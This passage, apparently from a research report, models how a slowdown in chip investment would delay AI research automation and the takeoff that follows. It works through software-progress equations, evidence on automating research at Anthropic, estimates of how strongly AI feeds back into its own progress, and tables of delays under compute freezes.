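Software grows at a steady rate when the top and bottom of the first equation grow equally fast. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of software. The top grows because people, automation and compute all contribute more. Automation's part follows from the second equation: as AI takes over tasks, the remaining share shrinks, and this makes effective labour grow at v × f times the growth rate of effective compute. Setting the two sides equal gives:

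β × growth of S = α × (labour growth + v × f × growth of effective compute) + ε × compute growth

Adding β × compute growth to both sides turns software growth on the left into growth of effective compute. Rearranging then gives:

growth of effective compute = [α × labour growth + (β + ε) × compute growth] / (β − αvf)

The formula holds only while f changes slowly. This condition is easier to meet late in the process, when going from 90 to 95 per cent automation halves the work left for people but hardly changes f. The formula also requires αvf to be smaller than β. If αvf were larger, progress would keep accelerating without any growth in labour or compute. No combination of values in Kwa's ranges makes αvf larger than β, because αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3.

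Labour and compute are in the numerator of the fraction and automation is only in the denominator, so automation amplifies the contributions of labour and compute by the same factor and replaces neither. The table uses α = 0.2, ε = 0.7, β = 0.65 and v = 0.35, with labour doubling every year. In the slowdown, compute grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, which halves its logarithmic growth rate.

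| Automated share f | Effective compute, normal growth | Effective compute, slowdown | Progress lost, in orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year | 0.43 |
| 50% | 10.2-fold | 3.6-fold | 0.46 |
| 90% | 11.4-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.48 |
| 99% | 11.7-fold | 3.9-fold | 0.48 |

In every row, progress measured in orders of magnitude is about 55 per cent of what it would be without the slowdown. A shortage of chips therefore reduces a partly automated developer's progress by about the same proportion as that of a developer without AI help, and by slightly more in absolute terms.

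The figure is above 50 per cent only because hiring continues. If staff growth also halves, exactly half of progress remains. With labour doubling each year, other values in Kwa's ranges give between 52 and 61 per cent. If labour had two thirds of the combined weight, as in the OpenAI estimate that Whitfill and colleagues cite, 66 per cent would remain. A freeze slows progress much more, leaving about a tenth with the table's values.

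The amplification in the table looks small compared with the first section's result because that result, in which going from no automation to 90 per cent made software improve 1.6 times as fast, was the immediate effect. Faster progress soon uses up the easier improvements, so the boost fades unless automation keeps advancing. The effect of a slowdown also builds up gradually. If compute growth halves after a period of steady growth, effective compute at first grows at about 80 per cent of its old rate, falling to two thirds after one year and 61 per cent after two.

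### How far the dates move

The long-run formula can't give dates, so we also ran Kwa's equations forward from January 2026. We used the same values as in the table, started f at 37.5 per cent, and kept human labour on Kwa's path throughout.

| Path of compute | 90% automation | 99% automation | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's path | spring 2029 | early 2033 | 3.9 years |
| Growth halved in 2027 and 2028 only | spring 2030 | mid-2034 | 4.3 years |
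| Growth halved from 2027 onward | autumn 2030 | autumn 2038 | 8 years |

The lasting slowdown delays 90 per cent automation by a year and a half and 99 per cent automation by more than five years, which doubles the time between the two. In this calculation, slower compute growth is enough to push near-complete automation past 2036, even without the other setbacks in Kwa's example of a wall.

A two-year slowdown does far less damage: the developer reaches 99 per cent automation only about 17 months late.

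### Are people really the bottleneck?

These results depend on Kwa's assumption that AI finishes its share of the work quickly and then waits for people. Recent evidence from Anthropic mostly supports this assumption. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an Anthropic study which found that AI agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. By August, the agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. Human code review had already become a constraint by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

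The assumption that automated work is never scarce holds up less well. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April, that use has been worth more each month, at the prices customers pay, than the company's personnel costs excluding pay in shares. Running Claude costs Anthropic less than those prices suggest, but the growth shows how much computing AI labour can use. A developer short of chips would have to ration its agents, which Kwa's model cannot represent. For this reason, the 55 per cent figure is probably too high.

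The assumption about hiring looks cautious by comparison. Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). That is about 2.7-fold a year, though the count includes sales staff and lawyers as well as researchers. By our arithmetic, using this rate in the formula raises the share of progress that survives a slowdown only from 55 to 57 per cent.

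### How much research does AI do now?

The best public measure of research automation is the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic published in September. It rates the company's research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by doing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

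Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records from July, which it grouped into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the ratings, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. The index therefore relies on an AI's ratings of its own contribution and on records from a single company.

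Kwa's f depends on how much human time a task still takes, so none of these percentages is the same as f. The value of f ranges from zero, if only AL5 tasks count as automated, to above 90 per cent, if AL3 is enough. For illustration, if people spend a tenth of the former time on tasks that AI leads, half on tasks where AI collaborates, and the full time on the rest, researchers get through about 2.2 times as much work, which corresponds to an f of 55 per cent. This is compatible with Kwa's central path, which reaches 59 per cent at the start of 2027, but different guesses about supervision time would change the result considerably.

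The speed of the change is harder to reconcile with the model. Between February and August, the ratio of Claude-led tasks to all other tasks rose at least 35-fold. In Kwa's model, the ratio of automated to manual tasks rises only about 1.5-fold in six months with central values, and about 2.2-fold with the fastest automation in his range. Taken at face value, the index implies that v is about nine times his central value, which would bring the feedback close to sustaining itself as f approaches 100 per cent (our arithmetic).

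We doubt that v is that high. Much of the increase could come from staff handing over work that AI could already do, since managers can reassign tasks much faster than models improve. A single new model may also have moved many similar tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once.

Other indicators have similar problems. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September, but Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or report how much of the code people had to correct. Engineers also submit far more code than before, but the report on Anthropic's workforce cautions that this code isn't necessarily better, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

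OpenAI claimed in an early September post (mentioned briefly in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) that it had built an "automated research intern", based on its own measurements. OpenAI means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The claim is about how long a task AI can handle, not how much of the company's research it does, so it can't be turned into a value for f. The intern is also unlikely to be reliable without help, given how often OpenAI's agents fail at tasks of even four to eight hours.

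Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose several measures, including capital's share of research spending. Anthropic's comparison of Claude use with personnel costs is close to this measure, but it covers the whole company, not just research, and values Claude at retail prices.

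### Has progress doubled in speed?

A high automated share of research matters less if progress hasn't become much faster. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company wrote in an amended prospectus that it might soon reach this threshold, but hadn't found that any current model had done so.

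Anthropic changed its position on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a second amendment in which the company says it has now met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", though it had not observed this in current models. The safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concludes that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

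The new determination is therefore mainly a forecast. It is plausible, because the acceleration METR assessed in October was already close to twofold, but nobody has yet shown that a doubling has occurred and lasted. Anthropic's data on the pace of progress also arrive with a delay, so the company may recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened, as Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) notes.

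### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Even a lasting doubling wouldn't mean that AI progress could do without more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set a stricter test. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This happens if the following product is greater than one:

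return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

Each term is an elasticity, like ε in Kwa's model. The product is the size of the improvement produced by one pass through the loop, relative to the initial improvement. If it exceeds one, each improvement leads to a larger one. Kwa's model has an equivalent test, with αvf/β as the product.

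The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. The index rises about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Dividing one by 6.5 gives the required strength of the remaining term, the effect of capability on research effort. Each extra index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

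Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on that term, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still in doubt. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That gain works out to 9 per cent for each of the 16 points, well short of 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also point out that research gains less than individual workers do, because labour is only one of its inputs. If labour has a third of the weight among those inputs, the return falls to about 3 per cent a point (our arithmetic).

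Other assumptions could reverse the conclusion. The researchers list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort unchanged, this would more than double the return to research and lower the required gain to about 7 per cent per index point, below their own figure of 9 per cent. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point (our arithmetic). The researchers think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

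But research effort may have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If the extra effort brought little extra progress, the return to research is lower and the requirement is higher. We think the negative conclusion is more likely right than wrong for now, mainly because correcting the self-reported productivity gain for labour's limited weight makes a large difference.

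Both models put the feedback below the strength it would need to sustain itself, but they differ on how far below. With our central values, Kwa's loop has about 4 per cent of the necessary strength at the start of 2026 and would have 11 per cent at full automation. The 9 per cent estimate corresponds to 60 per cent of the necessary strength, or about 20 per cent when corrected for labour. In the long run, a loop at 20 per cent makes progress 1.25 times as fast as it would be without feedback, and one at 60 per cent makes it 2.5 times as fast. If METR's 1.9-fold acceleration came entirely from feedback and proved permanent, the loop would have a little under half of the necessary strength (our arithmetic).

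This disagreement matters less for a funding slowdown than it seems to, because halving compute growth removes about the same proportion of progress whether the feedback is weak or strong, as long as the loop is below full strength. A developer with strong feedback progresses faster to begin with, so it still reaches any given capability sooner, but it loses more progress in absolute terms for each year of slow compute growth.

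Visible acceleration can also stop without any change in funding. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Progress slows again if those algorithms approach a natural limit or others become the bottleneck. For example, code that already uses chips at half their theoretical efficiency can become at most twice as fast. If a spurt ended during an investment slowdown, an observer could easily mistake the investment slowdown for the cause.

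While research is only partly automated, revenue makes a slowdown less likely to become severe, because better models earn more money, which can pay for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model but don't estimate its strength. They note that AI companies fund most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations, not with current revenue. That may be starting to change at Anthropic, which made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae.

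### Would a slowdown starting now come before the threshold?

By the strictest definition, a slowdown that began now would come while research is only partly automated. The available estimates suggest that the feedback from AI to AI research can't yet sustain itself, so compute still drives progress. The slowdown would also come before the Automated Coder milestone, since Claude had not reached full autonomy in any kind of research work that Anthropic measured in August.

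A slowdown now would come when automation already matters. AI already leads about a quarter of the research at one major company and has probably made some of that company's progress considerably faster. If Anthropic's twofold acceleration is the threshold, a slowdown now would begin roughly at that threshold.

Lead times for chips and data centres complicate this answer. On Kwa's central path, AI can do 77 per cent of research tasks by the start of 2028 and 88 per cent by the start of 2029. Funding cuts at the end of 2026, before the threshold, could therefore cause a chip shortage when research is already largely automated.

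Nobody can date the threshold precisely. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. If the feedback is already close to sustaining itself, a slowdown that appears to come early could be too late to postpone the takeoff by much.

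## Can fully automated research keep accelerating without more compute?

While people still do part of the research, the feedback between better AI and faster research is probably too weak to sustain itself. Full automation strengthens it, because the research staff then consists of copies of the developer's own AI, and better software lets the developer run more copies on the same chips. If this is enough to keep progress accelerating, a fully automated developer could get through a funding slowdown with the chips it already has. Otherwise, progress slows until someone pays for more chips.

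### The condition

With research labour included, the law of software progress reads:

growth rate of S = k × L^α × C^ε / S^β

Once AI does all the research, L is the number of AI researchers that the developer can run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number for OpenAI. Each day, the company's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), and a model uses around 500,000 tokens to do a day of human research work. That gives about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more compute to run than today's models.

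If compute is fixed, L can grow only through software. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so each doubling of S multiplies research output by 2^α. It also makes the next improvement harder, by a factor of 2^β. Together:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(α − β)

Progress speeds up if α is larger than β, which gives the condition for software-only acceleration:

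r = α / β > 1

Software can also make each AI researcher more capable instead of reducing the compute it needs. Chan and colleagues treat a gain in capability as equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. Greater efficiency increases the research that AI does per unit of compute, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. That share never reaches zero in the model, so developers approach full automation without reaching it.

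The table shows how much the outcome depends on which side of the threshold r falls. The upper case is Chan and colleagues' own example, with α at 1.40 and β at 1.01. The lower case keeps β at 1.01 but uses only labour's 67 per cent share of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate for OpenAI, which is 0.95 for labour and compute combined. In both cases, the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months. We calculated the two lower rows ourselves.

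| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.64 | 4.5 months | 12 months | 34 months | 11 years |

In the first row, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as at the start. In the last row, each doubling takes 29 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

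### How large is the ratio?

Davidson and Houlden define r as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research input doubles. Their central estimate is 1.2, just above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. By our arithmetic, if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, each doubling of software takes 2.8 times as long as the last when r is 0.4, 11 per cent less time when r is 1.2, and 39 per cent less when r is 3.6. Kwa's central values for α and β, which he chose for a different purpose, would put r at only 0.3.

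Davidson and Houlden's model also depends on how much the pace of software progress jumps immediately when AI takes over the research, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put the jump at between twofold and 32-fold, and the room for improvement at six to 16 orders of magnitude. As software approaches its limits, r falls. They conclude that, without extra compute, AI would probably (about 60 per cent) make more than three years of progress at recent rates in less than a year, but that more than ten years of progress in one year is unlikely (about 20 per cent). The initial jump alone could deliver a few years of progress even if r is below one, so the 60 per cent is not the probability of a self-sustaining loop.

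The best historical evidence comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared software progress with research effort in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But Chan and colleagues report 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1, where the loop fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field, which is a crude proxy.

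A more serious problem with applying these estimates to a funding slowdown is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on bigger experiments, or on algorithms that help mainly at larger training scales, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Chan and colleagues accept that r would therefore be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly.

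Some of the errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and a count of researchers doesn't reflect how much more a brilliant one contributes. If AI researchers become much better as well as more numerous, r could be higher than the historical estimates.

### Can more researchers make up for missing experiments?

Better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips for their experiments. This could stop research from accelerating, depending on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for instance because researchers choose their experiments better or start with small ones. They are complements if more thought is of little use without more experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of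 substitution, σ. When wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs increases its compute per worker by σ per cent. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

The next table shows how much research effort rises when a developer adds researchers but no compute. It is our own illustration and weights labour and compute equally.

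| | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 30-fold | 2,550-fold |
| Borderline (σ = 1) | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |

If researchers and compute are complements, adding researchers while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The first hundredfold increase in researchers achieves nearly all of the possible gain, so another hundredfold increase adds almost nothing.

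Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for a software-only explosion. If labour and compute are substitutes, r only has to exceed one. In the borderline case, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed one. With r at 1.39, labour's share would have to be at least 72 per cent (our arithmetic), more than either the 67 per cent that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI or the 41 per cent implied by the company's survey of its own researchers. If labour and compute are complements, new ideas would have to become *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then cause an explosion too.

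Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this time, and they measured how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response.

The first specification measures research compute in raw operations and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are clearly substitutes. The second divides research compute by training compute to count the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

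The two results differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, companies seem to have been substituting it for researchers. If the price of experiments was rising even faster than wages, companies presumably spent more on them because they couldn't do without them.

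In the second specification, better algorithms do not relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. They make experiments more efficient, but they make the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. That number increases only if researchers learn to draw conclusions about large models from small experiments.

We put little weight on either number. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. With that assumption, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices. The assumption also implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. If experiments had been the bottleneck all along, software progress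 should have slowed as ideas became harder to find, yet it was fairly steady.

The assumed ratio of one to three may be wrong, since the first section's figure for OpenAI, a tenth of research compute for training, implies nine to one. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to their research teams or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

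Even if the second specification is right, a developer could run as many frontier-sized experiments after a freeze as before it, because the experiments would stop growing when its training runs did. But it couldn't use its growing AI workforce to accelerate software research, and its models would no longer improve through larger training runs.

### Better judgement instead of more researchers

The AI Futures Project expects experiments to become scarce, but thinks research may still accelerate if each one yields more progress. Its model divides the process into three stages.

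The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. To estimate when it will arrive, the modellers extend METR's time-horizon trend to the task length they think this milestone requires. They then adjust for slower growth in compute and labour, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that longer tasks become progressively easier for AI to master. Automated coding makes experiments faster to set up but doesn't increase the compute for running them, so further improvements in coding matter less and less.

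In the second stage, AI acquires what the project calls research taste, the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding has already sped up research, how good AI's taste is by then, and how quickly it improves.

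The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. The project defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, beats the best humans by twice as much as the best humans beat the median professional.

In the fastest simulations, the third stage becomes a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capability faster than the last. The condition for this is similar to the one for r. If each doubling of software makes the average experiment 2^τ times as valuable, then with a fixed number of experiments, progress accelerates when τ is greater than β (our notation). This can happen even if labour and compute are complements, because it doesn't depend on the number of researchers.

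Nobody has a good estimate of τ. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI is in some situations better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Taste may also depend on compute, if AI has to run experiments to learn which kinds of ideas succeed.

In the model, AI can go from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in a few months, or the feedback loop can fizzle out, so that reaching superintelligence takes more compute. With Eli Lifland's parameters, AI goes from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year in 26 per cent of simulations and in less than three years in 43 per cent. His own probabilities are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent. He thinks AI may speed up chip design and production, and that developers with a huge AI workforce will turn to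 research that needs less compute.

Those odds are too high for a developer in a funding freeze. In the model, a developer's compute can keep growing during takeoff, and Lifland expects automated chip production to matter most in the cases without a taste-only singularity. A developer that can't afford new chips gets neither benefit. It could still turn to research that needs less compute, and a shortage of chips would give it a strong reason to try. Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff goes than on when it starts.

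### Can millions of researchers work at once?

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, a larger research staff may not speed up progress proportionally. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing, whereas a second factory making the same product doubles output. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

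The law of software progress allows for some duplicated effort through α, but it assumes that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, finds this implausible for two reasons. First, some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments to run in parallel but don't make any of them finish sooner. Second, a million AI researchers have to come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions.

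He therefore adds another ingredient, "parallelization technology", which is anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them. If the technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual condition for acceleration still holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves more slowly than a certain rate, automation speeds up progress once but doesn't keep it accelerating.

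Chan and colleagues' example relies on an estimated α of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe of any research team. The table gives our calculations of the time until progress is ten times as fast, starting from the same 4.5-month doubling and keeping r at 1.39.

| Effect of doubling the researchers | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
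|---|---|
| 2.6 times as fast (Chan and colleagues' example) | 17 months |
| 2 times as fast | 23 months |
| 1.6 times as fast (the Full Takeoff Model's default) | 33 months |
| 2 times as fast, but the number who can work usefully at once grows only 80 per cent as fast as the total, in orders of magnitude | 6.2 years |

In the last case, software would have to improve about three-trillionfold, and it might well reach its limits before then. In the second case, the acceleration would stop if the number of researchers who can work usefully at once grew less than 72 per cent as fast as the total number.

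The best reply is that AI research could accelerate through better researchers rather than more of them. Trammell himself notes that each AI researcher could become more intelligent, and acquire better taste, much faster than people do. A single very good researcher doesn't need to coordinate with others. AI researchers may also be far easier to organise than human ones, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large, one-time increase in how many can work together. He concludes that limits to parallel work could delay an intelligence explosion but won't necessarily do so.

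Smarter AI doesn't remove the need to wait for training runs, however. In the first row of the table, software would be doubling every two weeks by the end, while the largest training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers would have to improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or use their efficiency gains to make training runs shorter. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.

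A funding slowdown slows research relatively little if the bottleneck is the time taken by steps that must happen in sequence, because the chips a developer couldn't buy would mostly have run more work in parallel. But Trammell gives faster chips as an example of what could shorten that time, and a developer without money can't buy those either.

### Three years without new chips

Suppose a developer reaches full automation just as its funding runs out, and its compute stays constant for three years. The table shows how much its software would improve under each of these answers. All the figures are our own. We assume that software initially doubles every 4.5 months, α is 1 and β is 0.72, which again makes r 1.39. We ignore the initial jump from automation and any contribution from people.

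| What limits research | Software after three years |
|---|---|
| Only the number of researchers, who can replace experiments | reaches its limits after about two years |
| The same, but the number who can work usefully at once grows 80 per cent as fast | 1,200 times better |
| *For comparison: steady progress at the starting rate* | *256 times better* |
| Borderline case, labour's share 67 per cent | 140 times better |
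| Borderline case, labour's share 41 per cent | 32 times better |
| Experiments, but each becomes 41 per cent more valuable whenever software doubles | 46 times better |
| Experiments, with no improvement in judgement | 13 times better |

A developer in either of the first two rows can wait out the investment slump, because its progress accelerates without new money. In the rows below the comparison row, progress slows throughout. In the last row, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the fourth takes 20 months.

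A slump that began before full automation would slow the developer down even in the first row. Suppose the developer reaches full automation with half the chips it would otherwise have had, but software that is twice as good. It can run the same number of AI researchers, but better software is harder to improve, so each doubling takes 1.65 times as long. Progress still accelerates, but software reaches its limits after three and a half years instead of two.

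We think the rows below the comparison are somewhat more likely than those above it, at least at first. The historical estimates of r are only moderately above one, and they come from years when compute was growing fast. Correcting for that growth with any published figure for labour's share brings the 1.39 used here below one. Our main doubt is that all these figures describe research organised by people, with scarce researchers and rapidly growing compute. A developer with 20 million AI researchers and no new chips would work on different problems, and nobody knows how productive that research would be.

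## Does investment matter less once AI does the research?

When funding falls, a developer may have to add chips more slowly, or may lose chips it already has. Once AI does the research, slower chip growth delays progress less than it would have before automation, because takeoff may be over before a large shortfall builds up. But existing chips remain at least as important, and may become more important, because the AI researchers run on them too.

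### Slower growth during takeoff

The developer in our earlier worked example reaches the Automated Coder threshold after three years. In Gan's calibration, it then needs 18 months to build AI that surpasses top experts. If compute grows normally until the threshold and then doubles every year instead of quadrupling, takeoff lasts 22.5 months. If compute stops growing at the threshold, takeoff lasts 31.7 months. The figures for this example are our own arithmetic.

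The earlier slowdowns did more damage, but they also lasted longer, so the table compares slowdowns of equal length. In each row, compute growth falls by half for 22.5 months and then recovers, while software keeps improving at its usual pace until the threshold.

| When the slowdown begins | Threshold later by | Takeoff longer by | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before the threshold was due | 5.6 months | 3.8 months | 9.4 months |
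| One year before | 4.0 months | 4.8 months | 8.8 months |
| Six months before | 2.0 months | 5.3 months | 7.3 months |
| At the threshold | none | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Six months into takeoff (which ends before the slowdown does) | none | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |

The same slowdown causes about twice as much delay if it begins at the start of the run-up as it does if it begins at the threshold. Likewise, a 31.7-month freeze delays the end of takeoff by 27.5 months if it begins three years before the threshold, and by 13.7 months if it begins at the threshold.

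The difference arises because slower growth reduces compute only gradually. Six months after growth halves, the developer still has 71 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after a year it has half. With a compute elasticity of 1/2, research that uses the same AI runs at 84 per cent of its normal speed after six months and 71 per cent after a year. In a late slowdown, AI has become so productive by the time the shortfall is large that little of takeoff remains. After an early slowdown, the developer reaches the threshold late and starts takeoff with only 52 per cent of its usual compute, a shortfall that a late slowdown would take almost a year to create.

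If software progress slows along with compute, an early slowdown delays the end of takeoff even more. If the proportionality result of Whitfill and colleagues applied immediately, the slowdown in the first row would cause a delay of 11.2 months instead of 9.4.

These results depend on takeoff being short. If takeoff would last 36 months without a slowdown, halving compute growth at the threshold adds 16 months, and a freeze stretches takeoff to about ten years. An early slowdown still causes a longer delay, but the gap is smaller. Halving growth for 52 months delays the end of takeoff by about 25 months if the slowdown begins at the start of the run-up, compared with 16 if it begins at the threshold.

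Existing chip orders further delay the effect of an investment slowdown. If investors stop paying at the threshold but chips already on order keep arriving for a year, compute growth slows only in the last third of an 18-month takeoff. Halving compute growth at that point lengthens the takeoff by about two weeks, and freezing compute lengthens it by about five weeks.

Runs of the AI Futures Model with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameter values support the same conclusion, although they compare permanent freezes in compute rather than slowdowns of equal length. Without a freeze, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.3 years later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 and takeoff lasts well over five years. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder is delayed by only about a year, but takeoff still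 lasts four years.

The later freeze therefore triples the length of takeoff, whereas a freeze in Gan's calibration doesn't quite double it. The effect is larger partly because the later freeze starts before the threshold and superintelligence is a more distant endpoint. But in the AI Futures Model, software also gets harder to improve as it advances, unlike in Gan's equation. We therefore think 31.7 months is more likely too short than too long.

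A very fast takeoff would make the growth of compute matter even less. Compute growth now accounts for roughly half of AI progress, so each year it contributes about half a year's worth of progress at today's pace. If automated research produces four years of progress in one year, continued compute growth would directly raise the total only to about 4.5 years, though it could reach five if the new chips also sped up software research. The number of chips at the start matters much more, since a developer with three times as many might go through the same takeoff two to three times as fast.

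### Losing nine tenths of the chips

Developers can lose chips in an investment slump if they can no longer afford to rent them or to replace old ones. At the 30 per cent annual depreciation that *GATE* assumes, a developer that bought no new chips would still take more than six years to lose nine tenths of its stock (our arithmetic). A sudden tenfold cut is more likely to come from a government or a war than from cautious investors, but imagining one shows how much a developer depends on the chips it has.

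The usual definition of effective compute gives poor answers here. Takeoff models generally multiply today's software efficiency by all the compute that a developer has ever spent on training. A modeller can represent a tenfold cut in two ways, and both go wrong:

- Reducing the accumulated compute tenfold makes AI capability fall by an order of magnitude overnight. In reality, the developer still has its best model, can go on training it, and can use it for research.
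- Leaving the accumulated compute alone and letting it grow more slowly makes the cut look too mild. Software keeps improving, and the model applies each new algorithm to training that the developer finished years ago. Progress then slows by only about half, or less.

A developer has to spend compute to benefit from a new training algorithm. The solution is to apply software gains only to new training compute:

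growth rate of capability = training compute per year × S / capability so far

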